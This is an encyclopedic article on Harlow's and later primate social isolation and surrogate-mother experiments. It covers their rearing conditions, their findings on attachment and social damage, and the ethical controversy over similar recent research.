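# Primate social isolation experiments and what they show about rearing and social behavior

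## The question, the animal and the ways of rearing it

In primate social isolation experiments, researchers raise a young monkey or ape without some or all of its normal companions, then record how it behaves among others of its kind. The best-known series began in the late 1950s at the University of Wisconsin under the psychologist Harry Harlow. His group took rhesus monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth, raised them with artificial mothers, with other infants or entirely alone, and later watched how they played, fought, mated and treated their own young. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and elsewhere have since followed far more monkeys through milder versions of the same treatment.

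The experiments bear most directly on whether a social animal needs company while it grows up to develop normal social behavior. Many people also conclude from them that children form values only because others care for them, play with them, correct them and show them how to behave. These influences are called social scaffolding. A value here means a lasting preference about outcomes, including how others fare, that guides choices across situations. A monkey that grows up alone and then cannot live with other monkeys seems to support this conclusion. But company could be a permissive cause, which must be present for a trait to develop at all, or an instructive cause, whose variation changes the form of the trait, and the two have very different implications for values. Researchers also observe only a monkey's behavior, such as playing, fleeing or biting an infant, so inferring what it prefers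 requires a separate argument.

### The feeding theory and its critics

In his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) described the view that most psychologists and sociologists then held. In this view, an infant begins life with a few primary drives, chiefly hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. The mother's face, voice and touch repeatedly accompany the relief of these drives, so they become rewarding in themselves, through the same conditioning that makes a laboratory rat respond to a signal for food. Love for the mother is therefore a secondary drive, learned from being fed. Many psychoanalysts also put feeding first, but they traced the infant's earliest tie to the oral pleasure of nursing.

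Harlow objected to the theory that infants love their mothers because they associate them with food. Laboratory work had already shown that secondary rewards lose their power fairly quickly once the food stops coming, whereas affection for a mother outlasts childhood feeding by decades and spreads to other people. The objection is good but not decisive, since a defender of the theory could reply that no laboratory animal gets as many pairings of signal and food as a nursing infant does. Settling the matter required separating the milk from the soft body that normally delivers it, which Harlow soon did with mothers made of cloth and wire.

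Clinicians had meanwhile approached the subject by studying harm to children. The psychoanalyst René Spitz reported in 1945 and 1946 on children growing up in institutions. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby and his colleague James Robertson studied young children separated from their parents during hospital stays, and Bowlby described a sequence of protest, despair and detachment. He also held that infants have a need to cling that does not derive from food.

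Spitz and Bowlby could not choose which children went into an institution and which stayed at home, and this limits what their reports can establish. A child in an orphanage may lack toys, space and varied surroundings as well as a parent. Wood, Gabrielle and colleagues (2021) note this difficulty in *Early Rearing Conditions Affect Monoamine Metabolite Levels During Baseline*, and add that parents who neglect or give up a child may also have passed on genes that put the child at risk. With monkeys, an experimenter can assign newborns to conditions at random, so that only chance determines how inherited differences are divided between the groups.

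### How a rhesus monkey normally grows up

Harlow chose infant macaques because a newborn child moves too poorly to show a preference, and by the time it can, the many influences of its first months cannot be separated. A macaque gives measurable responses from somewhere between two and ten days of age. Stephen Suomi, who joined Harlow's laboratory as a graduate student in 1968, recalled that the rhesus was chosen over other monkeys partly by chance (van der Horst, *John Bowlby and ethology*, 2009). Rhesus and capuchin monkeys were the two kinds that survived well in early laboratories, and capuchins would not sit through hundreds of test trials.

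A rhesus infant normally grows up in a large, quarrelsome family group. Wild groups that get little or no food from people average 32 animals, with about three adult females to each adult male, according to Cooper, Brent and colleagues (2022) in *The rhesus macaque as a success story of the Anthropocene*. Females stay in their birth group for life, while males leave around sexual maturity and join another.

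During the first month an infant spends nearly 90% of its time on its mother's belly and chest, according to *Variation in the serotonin transporter genotype is associated with maternal restraint*, and when it begins to wander off she holds it back or fetches it. In *Matrilineal social rank is associated with patterns of attention to social scenes*, Ford, Pilgeram and colleagues (2026) describe infants becoming more independent at around two months and turning from face-to-face contact with the mother toward age-mates and the rest of the group. In *Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys*, ten infants in a two-hectare enclosure went on to approach other infants, juveniles and adults as well as their mothers, with no special preference for the mother. Those that had shared more mutual gaze with their mothers in the first month began more social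 contacts at five months, though with ten animals and no experimental control this may reflect temperament as much as anything the mother did.

Infants are weaned at three to nine months, and a long juvenile period of play follows. A young monkey takes its rank from its mother's family, and younger sisters outrank older ones. Monkeys reach sexual maturity between three and four years old. A male that then moves to a new group usually enters at the bottom of its hierarchy and rises the longer he stays, while a female keeps roughly the rank her family gives her. A fertile female seeks out partners, stays close to each for hours or days, and typically mates with three or four males in one fertile period. Females with a regular food supply have their first infant at three to five years old and then about one a year until they are around 17.

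Two features of rhesus life affect how to interpret the isolation experiments. Rhesus monkeys fight more often and more severely than other macaques and do not reconcile afterwards, and an adult needs to know when to threaten and when to cringe or flee. A monkey that has never practiced these signals therefore has more difficulty in a rhesus group than it would among a more tolerant species. Normal animals also differ widely in how social they are. As Cooper and colleagues note, some wild males live alone, and low sociability is partly heritable, so researchers can't tell whether upbringing made a single monkey withdrawn without comparing it with others.

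Researchers usually multiply monkey ages by three or four to get human equivalents, but Vijayan and De Paris (2024), in *Nonhuman primate models of pediatric viral diseases*, caution that there is no agreed rule. One study assumed a factor of four for infant behavior, while another derived a factor of three from the diseases of old age. On this rough scale, six months of isolation from birth corresponds to the first year and a half to two years of a child's life, and twelve months to the first three or four years. The conversion is least reliable at the start, because a macaque is more mature at birth than a human baby; Vijayan and De Paris liken a two-week-old monkey to a toddler. It fits better later. *Validation of the Social Responsiveness Scale (SRS)* equates eighteen months in a monkey with mid-childhood, and multiplying by four gives six years. The monkey's own development may be an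 easier way to understand what isolation removes. A monkey isolated for its first six months misses the whole period of clinging, the turn toward age-mates at two months, and the first four months of play.

### How Harlow came to separate infants from their mothers

The first separations were meant to keep infant monkeys healthy and to help study learning, not to investigate love or loneliness. Sidowski and Lindsley, in *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, recount that import problems, disease and the price of monkeys led the Wisconsin laboratory to start breeding its own in the 1950s. Staff took forty infants from their mothers and raised them in separate cages, which kept them free of infection. Suomi remembered that Harlow, who was then studying learning, also wanted to trace how the ability to learn develops. Testing an infant alone every day would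 have disrupted its life with its mother, and she might have taught it things the experimenters did not know about.

The nursery succeeded by the standards of animal husbandry. Harlow reported in 1958 that his laboratory had separated more than 60 infant monkeys from their mothers 6 to 12 hours after birth and fed them from tiny bottles. He said they weighed more and died less often than infants raised by their mothers. But they clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and threw tantrums when caretakers took the pads away to wash them. Many also rocked and sucked their fingers and toes.

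According to Suomi, visitors had to point out to Harlow that his singly caged monkeys were already disturbed. Harlow was trying to produce disturbed infants with artificial mothers that shook them off or blew them away, and he complained to Bowlby that the infants kept coming back unharmed. Bowlby toured the rooms of singly caged monkeys and told him, "You do not have to produce psychopathology – you already have it!" The British ethologist Robert Hinde later told Suomi that he, not Bowlby, had made the remark, and Suomi suspected that both had. Harlow's laboratory had published on learning in isolated monkeys by 1956, but only afterwards studied their social and emotional life as a subject in itself. It then made the isolation deliberate and more extreme by keeping monkeys in closed metal chambers for the first three, six or twelve months of life, or for the second six months only.

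The first caged infants were not raised as part of a planned comparison, and Harlow had few normal animals to compare them with. In 1958 he could describe only two infants that he had watched growing up with their own mothers.

### The ladder of rearing conditions

Later experimenters added rearing conditions between a normal group and a closed box. The table lists the main conditions from most company to least.

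| Rearing condition | What the infant has | What the infant lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mother rearing | Its mother, other adults and usually a few age-mates | The size and range of a wild group |
| Peer rearing | Age-mates day and night, usually after a first month in a nursery | Its mother and all other adults |
| Surrogate-peer rearing | An inanimate surrogate in its cage, and age-mates for about two hours a day | Its mother, all other adults, and living company for the rest of the day |
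| Nursery rearing | Feeding and handling by people, and often the sight and sound of other infants | Its mother and other adults; also the touch of other infants, unless caretakers pair or group them |
| Surrogate rearing in a single cage | A surrogate, and the sight and sound of other monkeys | The touch of any living monkey |
| Partial isolation | The sight and sound of other monkeys from a wire cage | All touch, and so all clinging, grooming and play |
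| Total isolation | Food, water and warmth in a closed chamber | The sight, sound and touch of any other monkey |

The two lowest steps follow McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975), who distinguish in *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* between chambers without any social contact and bare wire cages where the animal can only see and hear other monkeys. The most exact descriptions of the upper steps come from the National Institutes of Health. In *Genetic and Environmental Determinants of Primate Biobehavioral Development*, Suomi describes a design where mother-reared, peer-reared and surrogate-peer-reared infants live apart for six to seven months, then all move into one large pen until puberty. Any difference that persists after the move must come from those first months, or from something that began then and sustained itself, such as a low rank in the new group.

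More deprived rearing conditions usually take away more than one thing. In the study by Wood and colleagues, staff randomly assigned 434 newborns to mother or peer rearing. Mother-reared infants lived with eight to twelve adult females, two adult males and one or two other infants of the same age. Peer-reared infants lived with three age-mates in an enclosure of the same size. They therefore lived without their mother or any other adult, spent a month in human care, and had one or two more age-mates. Wood and colleagues also had to replace the mother's milk with formula, and added fatty acids to it so that poor nutrition would not be mistaken for an effect of rearing.

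Infants classed as nursery-reared can also differ in how they were housed and how many companions they had. *Infant rhesus macaque (Macaca mulatta) personality and subjective well-being* describes a nursery where caretakers were present for 13 hours a day and attended to the infants every two hours. The infants lived singly, within sight and hearing of one another, until they joined small groups at about five weeks. *Paternal early experiences influence infant development through non-social mechanisms in Rhesus Macaques* reports that infants at the California primate center spent about a month in an incubator and then had a single companion of the same age and sex during the day.

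### How observers scored behavior

To compare groups, researchers define a list of behaviors, such as play bouts, threats and grooming. An observer then watches one animal for a fixed time and records how often each behavior occurs or how long it lasts. For isolates, the most important category is disturbance behavior, which includes rocking, huddling, self-clasping, self-biting and repeated aimless movements. The lists can be long. Warfield (2003), in *Attachment Bonds and Behavior in Free-Ranging Male Infant Rhesus Monkeys*, sampled more than 200 behaviors three times a week, from birth to ten months, in 23 male infants from the free-ranging colony on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico.

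Harlow used two kinds of measure in his early work. The first required no judgment. A device logged the minutes an infant spent on each surrogate, and another test counted how often the infant opened a door to look at one object or another. These measures are hard to dispute but narrow, since time spent on a surrogate does not show whether the infant was frightened or asleep. The second was an emotionality score, which Harlow used to measure fear. An infant spent three minutes in a strange room, six feet in each direction, and the score combined signs such as crying out, crouching, rocking and sucking. Two infants with the same score may therefore have behaved differently, one screaming and the other frozen in a crouch.

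A score of this sort is reliable only to the extent that different observers agree on it. McKinney and colleagues held that for any animal model of mental disorder, independent observers in different laboratories should be able to detect the same changes. Researchers usually check agreement by having two people score the same session separately and comparing their records. Harlow's 1958 paper gives no figures for agreement.

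Raw agreement can also overstate how reliable observers are. Suppose an isolate rocks so much that each of two observers marks rocking in 90 of 100 short intervals. Even if they placed their marks at random, they would agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for joint marks plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint blanks). Researchers therefore often report a statistic called kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two observers agree on 91% of intervals, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

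Even a high kappa does not rule out bias, because two observers can share the same expectation. An observer who sees a monkey rocking in a corner can guess how it was reared, and may then read an ambiguous grab as an attack. The risk is small for obvious signs such as self-biting and greater for finer judgments, such as whether a chase was playful or hostile.

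## Surrogate-mother experiments

Harlow got the idea for his artificial mothers from the Wisconsin nursery. Newborn monkeys on a bare wire floor barely survived their first five days. They did better with a wire-mesh cone to hold, and thrived when the cone had a terry-cloth cover. Harlow suspected that softness mattered to infants apart from milk, and he called its calming effect contact comfort. To compare contact comfort with feeding, he built surrogates that could provide either one without the other.

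### The cloth and wire surrogates

One surrogate was a block of wood padded with sponge rubber and covered in tan terry cloth. The other was a bare wire-mesh body that an infant could climb and hold while it drank. In the 1958 design both gave off heat, so they differed mainly in how they felt. Eight newborns each had both surrogates in cubicles attached to the home cage. For four of them only the cloth surrogate gave milk, and for the other four only the wire one did. Most infants could get all their milk this way within two or three days. For 165 consecutive days, a device recorded how long each infant spent on each surrogate.

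All eight infants strongly preferred the cloth surrogate. They spent around 18 hours a day on it, an estimate based on Harlow's remark that another group's nine hours was only about half as much, since he plotted these infants' hours as curves. They spent less than an hour and a half a day on the wire surrogate. Harlow added in *Love in Infant Monkeys*, a 1959 article for *Scientific American*, that infants fed by the wire surrogate stayed on it no longer than feeding required.

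The sample was small, but all eight infants preferred the cloth surrogate. If each had been equally likely to prefer either surrogate, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 256.

Harlow also raised some infants with only a wire surrogate and others with only a cloth one. The two groups drank the same amount of milk and gained the same amount of weight, so any difference in their behavior was not due to hunger. Wire-reared infants had softer stools, which Harlow took as a possible sign of stress.

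### The fear test and the open-field test

Because time on a surrogate might reflect only where an infant liked to sleep, Harlow also tested where infants went when something frightened them. He put a strange object into the home cage, such as a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. Infants fled to the cloth surrogate, even if the wire one had fed them. Early on, a terrified infant sometimes ran to the wire surrogate by mistake but soon left for the cloth one. After clinging to the cloth and rubbing against it, the infant would turn to look at the bear, and sometimes climbed down and approached it.

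The open-field test used the small, unfamiliar room described earlier, containing objects such as a crumpled piece of paper, a wooden block and a doorknob. By the time of his 1958 address, Harlow had tested four of the eight infants twice a week for eight weeks, with the cloth surrogate present in every other session. When the surrogate was present, the infants ran to it and clutched it. After a few sessions they began to use it as a base, leaving to handle an object and then coming back. Without it they often froze in a crouch, or ran from object to object screaming. They also clutched a cloth diaper in the room, but it never calmed them. The wire surrogate calmed them no more than having no surrogate did.

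The cloth surrogate's presence halved the infants' emotionality score. In the 1959 article, Harlow reported a larger difference, with scores nearly tripling when the surrogate was absent. The surrogate lowered scores in both accounts, and with so few animals the exact ratio matters little. Infants that had known only a wire surrogate had the highest scores, and the wire surrogate's presence did not lower them. They typically ran to a wall, clasped their heads and rocked.

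*Attachment Theory*, a review from March 2026, describes these wire-reared infants as having "avoidant attachment", a term from research on human children who keep away from a parent when upset. But an infant that gets no comfort from an object may not be attached to it at all, which is how Harlow interpreted the same behavior.

### Infants that met a surrogate at eight months

Four further infants had no surrogate for their first 250 days, though they could see and hear other monkeys in nearby cages. In the open-field test, they were as distressed as the other infants when the cloth surrogate was absent, and slightly more distressed when it was present. Only one of the four ever touched it there. These infants reacted to the cloth surrogate as just another strange object, which shows how much of its calming effect came from growing up with it.

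The staff then attached both surrogates to these infants' cages. For the first 12 to 48 hours, the infants screamed, tried to escape and stayed as far away as they could. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth surrogate, and some played with it so roughly that they tore it up.

Harlow gave two different accounts of how much comfort these infants eventually drew from the cloth surrogate. In 1958 he reported that after about 60 days it halved their distress scores, as it did for infants raised with one from birth. They still did not rush to clutch it, and usually approached only after a spell of agitation. In 1959 he wrote that it reassured them far less than it did the other infants, and that they quickly lost interest in it after a separation. Infants raised with a cloth surrogate from birth and separated from it at five and a half months still responded strongly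 to it 18 months later.

Harlow concluded that eight months of deprivation had left the four infants unable to form a lasting tie. That is a large claim to base on four animals. As he had pointed out in 1958, they were also about three months older when they first got a surrogate than the other infants were when they lost theirs, so some of the difference in clinging could be due to age. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion that a late attachment was possible but weaker.

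### Why the results count against the feeding theory

The four infants fed by the wire surrogate spent more and more time on the cloth surrogate, which had never fed them. This is the opposite of what should happen if an infant loves its mother because she relieves its hunger. On that theory, the infants should have grown more attached to the wire surrogate with every meal, so the result is more than a failure to detect a weak preference for wire in a small sample.

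The attachment also lasted too long to be a by-product of feeding. Harlow took the surrogates away from the first four infants at about five and a half months and retested the infants over the next six months. They opened a window more often to look at the cloth surrogate than to look at the wire one or an empty box. When the cloth surrogate stood in the strange room under a clear plastic cover, the infants were frustrated at first but soon played near it and brought objects to it. Although they could not touch it, they were much less distressed than when it was absent.

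Infants stayed attached even to surrogates that punished them. In an interview published by van der Horst, Suomi recalled that, besides the surrogates that shook infants off, Harlow tried one with a small catapult and one with spikes, and the infants came back to those too.

Feeding may still have played a small part. In *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*, Harlow and Zimmerman (1959) concluded that feeding was neither necessary nor sufficient for attachment, but they thought it probably made the attachment appear earlier and made it stronger at first. This is more cautious than Harlow's 1958 conclusion that milk was of negligible importance.

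Suomi said that the experiment all but demolished both the psychoanalytic account and the theory of secondary drives. It refuted their shared claim that attachment comes from nursing, but it did not rule out a role for learning. A learning theorist could count soft contact as a primary drive and argue that an infant comes to love whichever object supplies it. This revised theory fits well with the behavior of the infants that feared a cloth surrogate until they had lived with one.

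Another of Harlow's infants showed how strongly experience can determine what an infant becomes attached to. It was born a month early, before the staff had made a proper head for its surrogate, so it spent 180 days with a surrogate whose head was a plain wooden ball. When it later got two surrogates with painted faces, it turned both heads around to show the blank side. It did so again each time the experimenter turned them back, and eventually it took the heads off.

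Infant monkeys seem to need no teaching to prefer softness. They clung to cloth pads at one day old, without being rewarded or shown how. The preference lasted for months and guided what they did in the home cage, in a strange room and at a window. In these respects it resembles a value, but it concerned only the infant's own comfort. The experiments did not test whether a monkey cared how another monkey fared, so they cannot show that such concern would also appear in monkeys raised without company.

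### Which features of a surrogate matter

A cloth surrogate is soft, has a shape that an infant can grip, and may be warm or move. Harlow and his students varied these features one at a time.

*Preference for various surrogate surfaces among infant rhesus monkeys* tested texture most directly, by comparing surrogates with different surfaces. The infants clearly preferred some surfaces to others.

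To test whether clinging mattered apart from softness, the group compared a cloth surrogate with a flat sloping board covered in the same cloth. Harlow and Zimmerman reported preliminary results from four infants suggesting that being able to cling mattered too. In a related comparison, Harlow found that infants with both a padded crib and a cloth surrogate spent more time on the crib, probably because the surrogate was too steep to sleep on, but clearly preferred the surrogate in the strange room. Infants can therefore spend more time on one object yet prefer another for comfort under stress, and the fear tests are the better evidence of attachment.

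Experiments on the surrogate's warmth gave mixed results. Harlow found that heating a cloth surrogate did not make it more attractive, and that infants readily left a heating pad for an unheated surrogate. He cautioned that his laboratory was always warm and that a cold room might change the outcome. *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes a later observation of two infants. One, raised with a warm surrogate, clung and explored less when the experimenters replaced it with a cold one, and recovered when the warm one returned. The other started with a cold surrogate and never became as affectionate as the first had been. With only one infant in each condition, the difference could easily be due to temperament.

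Movement had a clearer effect. All the infants Harlow tested preferred a rocking cloth surrogate to a stationary one, though the strength of the preference varied from day to day and from monkey to monkey. In *Nature of love*, Harlow and Suomi (1970) revisited milk, face, surface, motion and temperature, and designed a simpler cloth surrogate that was easier to build and better at getting infants to cling.

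William Mason, who had worked in Harlow's laboratory, and Gershon Berkson studied how a surrogate's movement affected an infant's development, rather than whether the infant preferred it. In 1975 they reported on infants raised from birth with similar artificial mothers that either stayed fixed in place or moved around the cage. The infants with stationary surrogates developed habitual body rocking, but those with moving surrogates did not.

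A machine with no social behavior was enough to prevent rocking, which observers in the isolation experiments count as a sign of damage from the lack of company. Rocking may therefore come from a lack of movement rather than a lack of companions as such, and a monkey that does not rock has not necessarily developed normally in other ways. Mason's group later used living substitutes too. Wood, Mason and Kenney (1979), in *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys*, found that monkeys raised with dogs looked at pictures longer and more often than monkeys raised with inanimate surrogates.

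### Mothers that adopted soft toys

The cloth and wire experiments tested only the infant's attachment to its mother. *Triggers for Mother Love*, a 2022 paper by the Harvard Medical School neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone, suggested that softness also triggers the mother's attachment to her infant. Livingstone, who studies vision, came to the subject by accident in 2013, when a macaque in her laboratory gave birth to a stillborn infant. The mother became distressed when Livingstone removed the body, but when Livingstone offered her a stuffed mouse, she seized it and calmed down. From then on, the laboratory offered mothers a soft toy whenever it took their infants away for research.

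The paper describes eight observations of five mothers over ten years. Livingstone told Harvard Medicine News that three of the mothers, which had five infants between them, carried a toy for weeks or months, mostly holding it to the chest. The other two ignored the toys and showed no distress at losing their infants. One mother chose a stuffed animal over a hard baby doll, and another chose one over a hard rubber toy. In one case, a mother that had carried a toy since the morning she gave birth kept it when staff tried to return her infant later that day.

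Livingstone proposed that a female monkey bonds with the first soft thing she meets after giving birth, much as some young birds follow the first moving object they see. She had expected mothers to recognize a baby monkey by sight.

The observations only weakly support this explanation. Only two mothers had a choice between soft and hard objects, and those objects also differed in shape and in how easily a monkey could hold them. It is also unclear whether a mother mistook the toy for an infant or found it comforting, as infants find cloth. Unlike Harlow's newborns, these monkeys were adults that had lived among other monkeys, so their behavior is weak evidence of which preferences appear without experience.

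Other scientists strongly protested the paper. *Triggers for better science* (2022), a letter on behalf of 260 co-authors who work on animal behavior and welfare, objected to separating mothers from infants and to the quality of the research. The journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, declined to publish the letter. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Researchers Call on NIH to Stop Funding Primate Experiments*, the paper avoided retraction because a review board had approved the work.

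CBS News' *Harvard study on monkeys reignites ethical debate over animal testing* reports scientific complaints from two of the letter's signatories. Alan McElligott said Livingstone appeared to have repeated Harlow's work, and Holly Root-Gutteridge said Livingstone had ignored the existing literature on attachment. Root-Gutteridge also suggested that researchers could have studied wild macaques that lost their infants naturally. Such a study would have avoided the separations, though a field researcher could not easily control which soft object a mother encountered or when.

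Critics objected on ethical grounds to how the laboratory treated the mothers and infants. According to Harvard Law School's Animal Law & Policy Clinic, the laboratory kept each mother alone during pregnancy, then anesthetized her soon after the birth and took her infant. In February 2023 the clinic and a primate research group at the University of St Andrews asked the National Institutes of Health to stop funding such experiments, and more than 380 scientists, doctors and academics joined them. In the clinic's *More Than 380 Scientists Call for an End to Funding* (2023), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argued that only extraordinarily important benefits could justify taking the infants, and that he saw none. Catherine Hobaiter, who leads the St Andrews group, said it was contradictory to defend separated monkeys as models of anxiety while maintaining that separation causes them little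 distress.

In *Professor Livingstone’s Statement About Recent Concerns*, Livingstone replied that her laboratory does not pursue maternal attachment as a line of research. She said that the toys were meant to comfort the animals, and that the findings might help women after a miscarriage or stillbirth. Her reply answers the charge that she separated mothers and infants to study their grief, but not the objection to the separations themselves, which her research on infant vision required.

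Livingstone also wrote that newborns given soft toys were "behaviorally indistinguishable from infants reared by their mothers." She cited no comparison, and a calm newborn holding a toy is weak evidence for a claim about rearing. Harlow had been just as optimistic about his cloth-reared infants.

### What surrogate-reared monkeys lacked

In 1958 Harlow judged that infant monkeys loved a cloth surrogate as strongly as a real mother and got as much security from it. He joked that he had engineered a superior mother, one with endless patience that never scolded or bit. But he had only two mother-reared infants for comparison, and his tests measured the infants' attachment to the surrogate, not how well they could get along with other monkeys.

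Infants raised without mothers became reclusive even when they were not completely isolated, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow’s Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact*. In *Social Deprivation in Monkeys* (1962), Harry and Margaret Harlow reported that monkeys raised alone with cloth surrogates grew up socially and sexually abnormal despite their attachment to the surrogates. Moving surrogates did not prevent social problems either. In *Effects of maternal mobility, partner, and endocrine state on social responsiveness* (1977), Anderson, Mc Kenney and Mason tested four- to five-year-old monkeys that had spent their first year with moving or stationary cloth surrogates. Males raised with moving surrogates generally held back from social contact at first.

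The surrogate's lack of reaction, which Harlow admired as patience, may have contributed to the monkeys' social problems. A cloth surrogate does nothing when an infant bites it or tears its cover, whereas a real mother pushes the infant away and a playmate bites back or leaves. A monkey reared only with a surrogate therefore has no chance to learn how hard it can bite in play, or what another monkey's threat means.

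Daily play with other infants seemed to supply much of what surrogate-reared infants lacked. The Harlows found that infants with cloth surrogates and as little as twenty minutes a day in a playroom with age-mates came to play much as mother-reared infants did. The groups were too small to measure how far age-mates make up for a missing mother, which only later trials with hundreds of infants could do. Play also combines touch, movement and practice at reading signals, so the comparison cannot show which of these the infants needed.

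## Infants raised in partial or total isolation

Infants raised with a surrogate had something to cling to, and some also had age-mates to play with. The Wisconsin laboratory raised other infants without a surrogate or age-mates, some in individual wire cages and others in closed chambers.

### Partial isolation in wire cages

Mason ran the first experiments on partial isolates while he was Harlow's student. According to *Maternal Deprivation Experiments in Psychology* (Stephens, 1986), a critical survey written for three anti-vivisection societies, the infants lived alone in wire cages until they were 28 or 29 months old. Mason then compared them with monkeys caught in India. The isolates responded poorly to other monkeys' signals, and their grooming, sexual behavior and aggression were abnormal. New surroundings also upset them more. The groups also differed because the wild-born monkeys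 had gone through capture, a long journey and a stay in a zoo. Those hardships should have made them more disturbed than the isolates, though perhaps only the hardiest survived.

In 1962 the Harlows described a larger group of 56 partial isolates. Some stared blankly or circled their cages over and over. In a few, after several years alone, one arm would slowly rise while the monkey looked elsewhere, and the monkey would jump in fright when it noticed the arm. Others bit themselves, usually without breaking the skin, but under stress a considerable number of monkeys injured themselves so badly that staff killed them.

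In 1971 Suomi and colleagues compared older partial isolates, which had lived alone from birth, with monkeys that had spent their infancy in the wild and then lived alone in the laboratory for 9 to 15 years. Stephens reports that the isolates changed somewhat with age but remained withdrawn and kept injuring themselves.

Partial isolates became disturbed even though they could see, hear and smell other monkeys all day. Watching other monkeys evidently does not replace touching them. The result also makes it unlikely that a lack of sights and sounds explains all of the damage in more severe isolation.

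### Total isolation for three, six or twelve months

In *Total social isolation in monkeys*, Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow (1965) took away the sight and sound of other monkeys as well. They put newborns into a stainless-steel chamber a few hours after birth, and the infants met no other animal and no person until the experiment ended. According to Knowt's *Total Social Isolation in Monkeys Study Notes*, a student summary of the paper, the lights stayed on, a steady 70-decibel noise masked outside sounds, and the infant could move about and explore by touch. Loud noises from the corridor still got through, and the infants froze or listened.

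Harlow wanted to deprive infants of company while leaving basic sensory experience intact, but Stephens doubts that he managed it. In a 1964 report, Harlow's group counted the feel of the cage's iron bars as stimulation. Stephens objects that monkeys experience far more stimulation than this even in an ordinary laboratory. Total isolation therefore removes sensory variety as well as company, and a difference between total isolates and normal monkeys could come from either.

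Besides the three groups isolated from birth, a fourth group, the late isolates, spent only their second six months in the chamber. All the groups were small. The three-month group had six monkeys, and a later follow-up covered eight isolates in all. After release, isolates met normal monkeys of their own age in a playroom.

| Time in the chamber | Reaction to release | Later behavior with age-mates |
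|---|---|---|
| Birth to 3 months | Extreme withdrawal; one monkey stopped eating and died | Normal play within about a month |
| Birth to 6 months | Huddling, rocking and self-clasping | Very little play with normal monkeys; some with other isolates after several months |
| Birth to 12 months | Huddling, rocking and self-clasping | Almost no social behavior; staff ended the sessions after ten weeks |
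| 6 to 12 months | No severe shock | No severe lasting damage |

The three-month isolates reacted worst to their release. One starved, and a second would have died if staff had not force-fed it. Yet the survivors soon played well with normal infants. In an earlier series at Wisconsin, three months of isolation had no noticeable effect on seven of eight infants, so the initial shock seems to vary considerably between small groups.

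Six months of isolation had much more lasting effects. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes eight months of daily playroom tests in which pairs of six-month isolates met pairs of normal age-mates. Throughout, the isolates explored, approached, threatened and played less than the normal monkeys, and they spent much of their time in rigid postures or disturbance behavior. But in the fifth month they began to play with each other. Their play was clumsy, but it rose from nothing to a respectable level. They also began to threaten each other, though not the normal monkeys, which often attacked them without provocation.

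Twelve-month isolates made no such progress. By then the normal monkeys were old enough to be dangerous, and they mauled the isolates so badly that the isolates would not have survived further sessions. A year of isolation "almost obliterated the animals socially", in a phrase Stephens quotes, although Harlow's group had expected the second six months to add little to the damage of the first.

The playroom tests may have understated the isolates' social abilities, because a monkey that huddles while a stronger age-mate bites it will score close to zero for play, even if it would play with gentler companions. The six-month isolates played with each other, which suggests that the scores were indeed too low. This problem also makes the twelve-month result harder to interpret, because those isolates faced the most aggressive companions and had the least time to adjust.

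### The isolates as juveniles

Gary Mitchell and colleagues tested the isolates again when they were 28 to 44 months old. Eight isolates and eight socially experienced controls each briefly met twelve strangers: four adults, four age-mates and four younger juveniles. The isolates were more fearful and aggressive than the controls, played less and showed less sexual behavior. They also made bizarre, ritualized movements. Those isolated for six months attacked other monkeys. Those isolated for twelve months made many threats but did not follow them up, and they showed almost no friendly behavior.

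The isolates attacked unusual targets. Some brutally beat juveniles, and some attacked large adult males that could easily have killed them. McKinney and colleagues add that a grown isolate will readily attack a newborn, which a normal monkey rarely does.

Isolates attacked large males as well as infants and juveniles. This pattern fits better with fear and an inability to judge what another animal is or what it will do than with a mere lack of concern for others. A monkey that merely lacked concern would still protect itself by leaving large males alone. The attacks do not rule out a lack of concern, but an isolate's violence is poor evidence of what it prefers, because a monkey with ordinary preferences and no social skill might behave in the same way.

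Mitchell tested the isolates again at 42 to 54 months. According to Stephens, they had improved a little but were still socially inept, and hostility was increasingly replacing their fear. Testing that ended at one year would therefore have shown the isolates only as helpless victims and missed the danger they later posed to others.

### Duration, completeness and age at onset

Among monkeys isolated from birth, the damage increased with the length of isolation. Harlow described the monkeys isolated for two years in the laboratory's earlier series as "totally destroyed".

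The completeness of isolation also affected later behavior. Gene Sackett, another of Harlow's students, tested four-year-old monkeys from many rearing conditions and found that those with the most deprived infancies were the most fearful, the most withdrawn and the least active. In unfamiliar surroundings, partial isolates explored less than controls, and total isolates explored the least. Female isolates were closer to normal than male isolates on these measures.

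The late isolates provide the best evidence about timing. They spent as long in the chamber as the six-month isolates, so duration cannot explain why they did so much better. They also came out at the same age as the twelve-month isolates, so age at release cannot explain it either. The difference must lie in the first six months, which the late isolates had spent outside the chamber. The next six months also matter for a monkey that was isolated for the first six, since twelve-month isolates were worse off than six-month isolates.

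Late isolates were both older and more experienced than newborns when they entered the chamber, so the comparison cannot show whether age or experience protected them. Mitchell and Clark tested an intermediate period by isolating infants from three to nine months of age with cloth surrogates. These isolates did worse than controls in sexual, emotional and dominance behavior. As Stephens points out, however, they also differed from one or both control groups in their access to mothers and age-mates, so the study does little to establish the age at which the risk declines.

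Many researchers took the timing results as evidence of a critical period, a stage of life when an animal must have certain experiences or suffer permanent harm. In *Environmental Influences*, the proceedings of a conference where Mason spoke on isolated primates, Glass (1968) reports that participants generally believed unmet needs very early in life often do irreversible damage. The strictest version of this idea was wrong, since later experiments with younger companions restored much of the isolates' social behavior. McKinney and colleagues keep the more modest claim that isolation does the most harm when it is total, starts at birth and lasts at least six months. Changing any of these conditions makes the effects milder or shorter.

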